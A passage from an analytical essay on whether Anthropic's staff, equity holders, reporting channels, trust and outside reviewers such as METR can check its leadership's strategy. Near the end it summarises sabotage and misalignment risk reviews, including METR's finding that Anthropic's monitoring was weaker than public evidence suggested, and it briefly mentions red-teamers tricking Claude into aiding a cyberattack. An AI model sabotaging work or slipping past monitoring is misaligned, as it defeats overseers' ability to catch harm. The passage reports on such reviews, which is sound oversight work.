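More recent numbers are more impressive. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports results from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic gained 22 of these people for every one it lost, while OpenAI gained 5.7 and Meta gained 3.

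A company that is growing fast will have a high ratio even if many people leave, so it helps to separate the two:

share of staff who leave in a year = growth rate ÷ (arrivals per departure − 1)

Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by about 97%. If 2025 was a typical year, Anthropic lost about 7% of the researchers and engineers it started the year with (1.52 ÷ 21), and OpenAI lost about 21% (0.97 ÷ 4.7). These rough estimates suggest that growth explains only part of the gap, and that researchers are less likely to leave Anthropic than OpenAI.

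Employees may have stayed because they believed in the mission, because the company listened to them, or because they were about to get rich from its shares. Zeki's data excludes managers, executives and non-technical staff, and it doesn't record anyone's reasons.

### Who remains

Supporters can take Coxon's resignation as proof that people hired for the mission can still act on their conscience. He passed the interview, worked among believers and still gave up his shares when he decided the company was wrong. Supporters and critics could both be right, because critics can argue that Anthropic lost one of the people most likely to object and kept the colleagues who shared his fears but found reasons to continue.

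A company can lose its doubters this way even while its retention figures look good. For example, a hypothetical company has 100 staff, 20 of whom doubt its strategy. Each year 30% of the doubters and 10% of the others leave, and the company hires nobody.

| | Doubters | Others | Doubters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| **After one year** | 14 | 72 | 16% |
| **After two years** | 9.8 | 64.8 | 13% |
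| **After three years** | 6.9 | 58.3 | 11% |

After two years, this company has kept about 75% of its staff, not far below the figure SignalFire celebrated, but it has lost half its doubters. So a high retention rate can't show that an organisation is keeping its critics. To find out whether it is keeping its own, Anthropic would have to compare the departure rates of people who had and hadn't questioned the strategy. It could perhaps use its staff surveys for this, though staff might stop answering honestly if they knew their answers were used this way.

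Hiring that only replaces leavers changes the result less than one might expect. If the company fills every vacancy and a fifth of the recruits are doubters, the doubters' share of staff still falls to about 13% after three years, because the new doubters leave quickly too.

But Anthropic has been growing, with 22 researchers arriving for each one who leaves, so its mix of opinions depends much more on whom it hires than on who resigns. Resignations matter more among long-serving staff. When someone who doubts the strategy leaves, a recruit with the same doubts can keep the mix of opinions unchanged, but can't replace that person's memory of what the leaders promised in 2022.

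### Equity and the cost of leaving

Employees who quit forfeit their unvested shares, which gives them a financial reason to stay until the shares vest. After that, leaving is easier because they keep the shares and may never need another salary. Someone with the average stake, worth more than $40 million at the listing, can afford to resign over almost anything once it has vested.

But anyone who holds the shares, vested or not, has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. They also have a reason to believe it deserves to, and that belief may matter more, because it can influence someone who would never knowingly trade safety for money.

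The incentive is stronger for shareholders who have more power over the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model would cut Anthropic's share price by 2%. An employee with $40 million in shares would lose $800,000. If arguing for the delay has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the matter, it costs that employee $800 on average. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, gives Amodei's net worth as $15.5 billion. If all of it were in Anthropic shares, the delay would cost him $310 million, and he can largely decide whether it happens.

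On these numbers, a junior employee has little financial reason to keep quiet, while the chief executive has a strong one to launch. Staff could therefore be a useful check on their leaders. However, an employee who angers a manager may lose far more than $800.

### Can people tell whether money is affecting them?

Joe Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic started an argument on LessWrong about whether he should take equity. One commenter thought that someone helping to shape Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune if the work showed that further training or deployment was unsafe. The commenter was less concerned about the shares Carlsmith said he already owned in other AI companies, because employees have much more influence over the value of their own company.

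Drake Thomas, who holds Anthropic equity, replied that owning it hardly affects his decisions. When he argues internally for something that would cost the company money, he isn't sure he has ever thought about his shares. He had considered giving up all his equity, mainly so that there would be one employee nobody could suspect of this bias. He thought giving it up would have done little for his judgement, because his social circle and the status of his job bias him far more.

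Another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, so never thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. Thomas agreed that this was a risk and that outsiders needn't believe him, but he remained confident about his own case. The objection is good, but it applies equally to anything else he might say about his motives. If people can't observe their biases, neither Thomas nor his critics can know whether status influences him more than money does.

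Another commenter accepted that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing is probably worse for one's judgement than owning shares, and concluded that employees should both refuse the equity and have a plan for the social pressure. That seems right, since a second source of bias doesn't make the first one harmless. But employees can refuse equity in a single decision, while they will have colleagues for as long as they work at Anthropic.

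Carlsmith granted most of the objection. He said the conflict of interest was real, especially for leaders, who have the most equity and influence. He said owning shares could bias his view of what was safe, or lead him to prefer what was best for his shares even when he saw clearly what was best for the world. He thought refusing equity would help a good deal with both problems, though someone who depends on a large salary can have similar ones.

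Even so, he decided to accept it for now because the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also wanted security, freedom to choose his later work, money for his own projects and the means to help his family or raise children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, and to reconsider once he knew more about his role.

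He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If only safety staff gave up equity, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more powerful, and good researchers who care about money might avoid safety work. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash instead would remove their conflict of interest but leave the leaders' much larger one.

One commenter suggested that equity could even help an internal critic. Outsiders trust a warning more if the person giving it has no shares, but an employee might persuade colleagues more easily by pointing out that a delay would hurt the employee's own equity too. Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss because he had given up his shares, but by then he could no longer tell colleagues that he also stood to lose from a delay.

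### Giving the shares away

Some employees have promised much of their equity to charity. One wrote in the same discussion that they had made a legally binding pledge to donate half, the most that Anthropic's matching scheme covered for them. Another explained that the company matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half their equity, and donations from later employees one to one, on up to a quarter.

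Pledges reduce what an employee stands to gain personally, but the charities' gain still depends on the share price, and matching makes that gain larger. The table uses a $40 million stake and assumes that Anthropic pays its match in shares.

| | Employee keeps | Charities get | Employee's loss if the price halves | Charities' loss if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No pledge** | $40m | $0 | $20m | $0 |
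| **Later employee pledges a quarter** | $30m | $20m | $15m | $10m |
| **Early employee pledges half** | $20m | $80m | $10m | $40m |

The early employee who pledges half cuts their own possible loss from $20 million to $10 million. But if they care as much about the charities' money as their own, they have $50 million to lose instead of $20 million. Someone who would be ashamed to oppose a delay so they could buy a bigger house might feel comfortable opposing it to fund malaria nets or AI safety research. People chosen because they want to do good may be tempted more by the money for charity than by the money for themselves.

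Some donors seem to have made their wealth more dependent on Anthropic's share price. An employee who helps colleagues plan their giving believed many had used money from earlier share sales to exercise stock options, which means buying more Anthropic shares at a price fixed in advance. For tax reasons, this could greatly increase how much they could eventually donate if the shares rose. Another commenter complained that time was running out, and that there is no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ends before you spend the money.

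Selling shares removes the conflict of interest, even if the employee keeps the money, but pledging them does not. Before the listing, staff could rarely sell, and the employee who had pledged half had not yet had a chance to. Now that the shares trade on the Nasdaq, anyone who is free to sell but doesn't is choosing to keep the conflict.

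## What would make a like-minded staff a stronger check?

An employee who sold every share would still have no more influence over a launch. Whether staff can correct a bad decision depends on three things:

chance of correction = chance that staff notice × chance that they speak up × chance that leaders act

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff notice 80% of the cases in which leaders drift from the mission, but only 5% of the errors caused by a belief nearly everyone shares. They report half of the problems they notice of either kind, and leaders act on a fifth of those reports. The table shows how often the company would correct each kind of mistake, and how much each change would help.

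| | Drift corrected | Shared errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 8% | 0.5% |
| **Staff always speak up** | 16% | 1% |
| **Somebody notices half of the shared errors** | 8% | 5% |
| **Leaders act on 60% of objections** | 24% | 1.5% |
| **All three changes** | 48% | 30% |

Encouraging employees to speak up does little to correct an error they share, because hardly anyone has an objection to raise. Employees can already argue with Dario Amodei on Slack, so open disagreement may be the kind of check Anthropic does best. Anthropic has more to gain from having people who notice what the others miss, and from giving objections more weight.

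### Real dissenters and assigned ones

The easiest way to get an objection to a popular plan is to ask a colleague to argue against it. Irving Janis recommended such devil's advocates as a protection against groupthink. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether these assigned critics work as well as people who really disagree.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read the arguments of three other people, which the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, participants learned that two of the others agreed with them that the sum should be low. For some participants, the third person agreed too. For the rest, the third person argued for a high sum, either out of real conviction or because the experimenter had asked for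 a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these, separating people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, whereas earlier research had found that real dissenters make people reconsider.

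Nobody in that experiment knew what the devil's advocate believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who participants knew believed the assigned position, one who they knew did not, and one whose beliefs they didn't know. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and the real dissenter produced better results than all three devil's advocates.

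Surprisingly, merely having the role of devil's advocate seems to have weakened the effect of a person's dissent even when they believed the position they were assigned. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". If Anthropic made its best-known internal sceptic the official critic of the race to the top, colleagues might start treating that person's sincere objections as part of the job.

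Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and the rest used dialectical inquiry, in which people set a plan against a rival plan built on different assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. No group held an ordinary discussion, so the study can't show how much either method improves on one.

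Nemeth's results matter less for the red teams that attack Claude to find its weaknesses. A tester who tricks Claude into helping with a cyberattack has found a flaw, whatever the tester believes about AI. But a red team for Anthropic's strategy could produce only arguments, and colleagues could admire those as an exercise without reconsidering the strategy.

A like-minded staff could be a stronger check if it included people who believe in the mission but reject the strategy. To hire them, interviewers would have to approve candidates who say the company shouldn't be building frontier models at all. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger frees other people to disagree even if the challenger is wrong. So a few open sceptics could make it easier for colleagues with private doubts to speak up, as well as noticing shared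 errors themselves.

The laboratory results probably overstate how much sceptics would help, though. Participants heard an unfamiliar objection once, whereas Anthropic's staff would hear the same person make the same objection for years and might stop listening. A group with more ideas also doesn't necessarily choose the right one, and in Stefan Schulz-Hardt's experiments disagreement helped far more when somebody in the group was right.

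### Reporting a broken rule

Anthropic's formal channels are better suited to catching drift. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities in its models.

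An Anthropic employee once explained online how they would use the company's anonymous reporting channel. They had forgotten the name of the internal link, so they found it in a list and added aliases for the next person. The link led to a short policy document and a reporting platform run by another company. Someone reporting a concern gets a random password and can log in later to exchange messages without giving a name. They can also do this from their own device or after leaving Anthropic.

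That employee evidently didn't use the channel regularly, and there seem to be no public figures on how many people do. An employee also wrote that the company treats the channel as a real option and expects staff to consider it. Low use could mean that staff raise problems openly, or that they don't think a report would help.

AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that the reporting policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. It doesn't cover every breach of the law or other kinds of misconduct, which Anthropic said it dealt with in other policies that were not yet public. Anthropic has since improved the channel. According to its safety policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), a new version of the reporting rules in February 2026 added more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could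 matter a good deal, since a worried employee often isn't sure that anyone has broken a rule.

By default, employees' reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took that job in 2024. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a report about the officer's conduct could go to members of the board instead. The exception is sensible, but it doesn't help an employee whose complaint is about a decision the founders made together.

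This system is good at catching the kind of lapses Anthropic has admitted to. In October 2024 the company reviewed its own compliance and found, among other things, that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal. An employee could have reported either problem by pointing to the rule. But when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in early 2026, an employee who thought this reckless had no violation to report, because the company had changed the rule.

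### Freedom to criticise after leaving

People who leave may be able to tell outsiders about problems they couldn't get anyone inside to act on. *What could be more topical on the EAF* contains the allegation that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses, which are promises not to criticise the company, in severance agreements. It allegedly backed off only after OpenAI faced public criticism for a similar practice. The same discussion accuses a co-founder of lying about how clear the clauses were.

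Anthropic said in 2024 that it was removing these non-disparagement clauses and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns. Later that year, it promised in its safety policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising such concerns publicly. The promise would be more secure in each employee's contract, because the company can rewrite its policy and did so completely in February 2026.

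This freedom may do more to counter shared errors than the reporting channel does. Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh could argue that Anthropic's strategy was wrong without using company secrets or showing that the company had broken a rule. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for someone with a specific complaint. A former employee who can call a safety test inadequate but can't describe it will have trouble convincing anyone.

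### Could the Long-Term Benefit Trust help?

Staff objections would carry more weight if they reached people who could overrule the executives. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders' special share controls the other three seats. The trustees choose their own successors, so neither the founders nor the shareholders appoint them.

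In April 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy to let the Trust's trustees request an outside review of its Risk Reports, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are. The trustees must also approve the reviewers, and they receive regular briefings. But none of these powers gives employees the right to take a concern to the trustees. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the share prospectus also denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who came to doubt the race to the top would have to work through the directors they elect.

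The trustees would also need to understand the problem. In October 2026 the four trustees were the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). None of them became known for work in AI. This should protect them from the assumptions of Anthropic's staff, but it leaves them dependent on those staff for information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

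One commenter on LessWrong proposed giving the Trust more full-time staff of its own. The commenter also wanted the Trust to employ one publicly known person who would hold no equity and whom Anthropic couldn't fire. This could be someone already on Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which looks for holes in the company's safety work. Such a person would know where to look and whom to ask, and Anthropic employees could take objections to them that executives had already rejected.

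Employees have a little formal power. Anthropic gives every employee except the co-founders Class E shares, which have no monetary value and carry votes only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters". In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

The staff's trust in the leadership therefore matters more than it might seem. If the trustees ever tried to stop the founders, employees could side with either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back, and he did within days. Anthropic's employees could also remove the check on their leaders if they loved them. But if they believed in the mission and kept some distance from the founders, they could protect the Trust just by withholding their votes.

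### What California protects

Some employees can also report concerns under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which the governor approved on September 29, 2025. The law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers, and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting process.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds. Anthropic passed the revenue threshold long ago (Mowshowitz puts its revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone), and its newest models very probably pass the compute threshold.

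Large developers must give staff a way to report concerns, update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and give officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The quarterly summary is probably the most useful part of the law for Anthropic's staff, because it takes their concerns to a board on which the Trust elects the majority. Executives can still dismiss a concern, but they can't so easily keep it from the directors.

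The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overhears something alarming may not qualify. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. That list does not include posting on X, as Coxon did. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) praises the secure internal channel and the requirement to tell workers their rights, but its overall verdict is that the law falls short on protecting whistleblowers.

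According to Plural Policy's summary of the bill, for a report to be protected, the employee must also believe in good faith that the company has violated the act or that its activities present a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes a catastrophic risk as one that endangers 50 lives or could cause $1 billion in damage.

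A researcher who found that Anthropic had hidden a model's ability to help make a biological weapon would have a strong case under this law. The case would be much weaker for one who thinks the company shouldn't train its next model because rivals will respond by speeding up. The risk of extinction that Evan Hubinger has described is substantial, but a lawyer could argue that it isn't specific. Coxon's complaint was also about strategy, so it is hard to see what he could have reported.

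Legislators could hardly protect every argument about strategy in the same way. If any employee who disagreed with a plan could claim whistleblower status, companies would struggle to run ordinary meetings, and regulators would have to separate warnings about weapons from opinions about competition.

### Asking outsiders to look

Outsiders can help catch errors that nobody inside has noticed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. The first assessment, a trial run, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that the risk of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own that led to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, one by its employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and the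 other by METR.

Later reviews seem to have had some effect on what Anthropic writes. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its opinion of the company's argument about the risks of AI automating research, along with an updated opinion that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Most critics have less influence than that, though it is easier to get a company to revise a report than to change a launch.

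Anthropic's next big assessment, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide posted on LessWrong, it covered the dangers of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR examined the first in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

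Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

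METR accepted the conclusion but thought much of the argument for it was weak. An employee who checked only the conclusion would have found nothing to object to. Checking the argument will matter more with each new model, because a company can't keep relying on limitations in its models that it is working to remove.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff had missed the problem. Hubinger had been just as frank in September, and some of his colleagues may have criticised the report before METR did. If so, METR's contribution was to put the objection on record, where executives had to answer it, though METR couldn't require them to do anything more.

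An outside evaluator who works alongside staff, with access to internal systems and discussions, could see more than one who reads a finished report. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is willing to accept such embedded evaluators on its own, but wants the rest of Amodei's plan for "Pacing the Frontier" to apply across the industry. An embedded evaluator could find out whether a team rushed a test, and could learn months before any journalist whether employees had objected to a decision.

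How much an outside evaluator helps depends on the terms of the evaluation. An evaluator who needs Anthropic's permission to publish, or hopes to be invited back, has some of the same reasons to soften a conclusion as an employee does. An evaluator who can report directly to the trustees has more influence, and one who must approve a release has even more. Requiring that approval would also let a mistaken evaluator delay a safe model.

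### Secrecy, cost and familiar faces

Anthropic has good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Its secrets include details of how to build powerful models and how to get around their safeguards. Amodei might also speak less frankly to staff if an evaluator were in the room.

Outside reviewers have been able to check confidential evidence, at least on a small scale. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and received evidence that Anthropic had not made public. It also ran a pilot assessment that year inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check this themselves, but they know that METR, which is outside the companies, has done so.

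The October review shows why such access matters. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The main drawback of stronger checks is delay. METR's October verdict came about three months after the date Anthropic's claim applied to, which is a long time in this industry. Waiting for a review before each release would make the review more useful but delay the release. Sceptics on the staff would also slow work, since a team that has to defend its purpose every week will get less done. If Anthropic's strategy is right, a less careful rival could benefit from some of that delay.

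A more awkward problem is that the outside reviewers may not be very independent. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, once worked at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. Few people can judge this kind of work, and many of them know each other, read the same forums and have similar fears about AI. Carlsmith's worry that Anthropic was hiring too many of the field's safety researchers applies here too, because a reviewer may be assessing old colleagues or a future employer.

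METR's October review is evidence that this closeness doesn't prevent harsh criticism. It is weaker evidence that a reviewer would catch errors the whole community shares, because METR was judging whether Anthropic's models were dangerous and had not been asked whether the world would be safer if the company stopped building them.

Anthropic would need different reviewers with a different assignment for that. Economists who study competition could examine whether rivals adopted safety rules because of Anthropic or regulators. They could also use internal records of what the company knew about its competitors, and when, to estimate how much its models had sped up the development of everyone else's. These economists wouldn't need to know how to align an AI model, and most have never had to decide whether to work at Anthropic.
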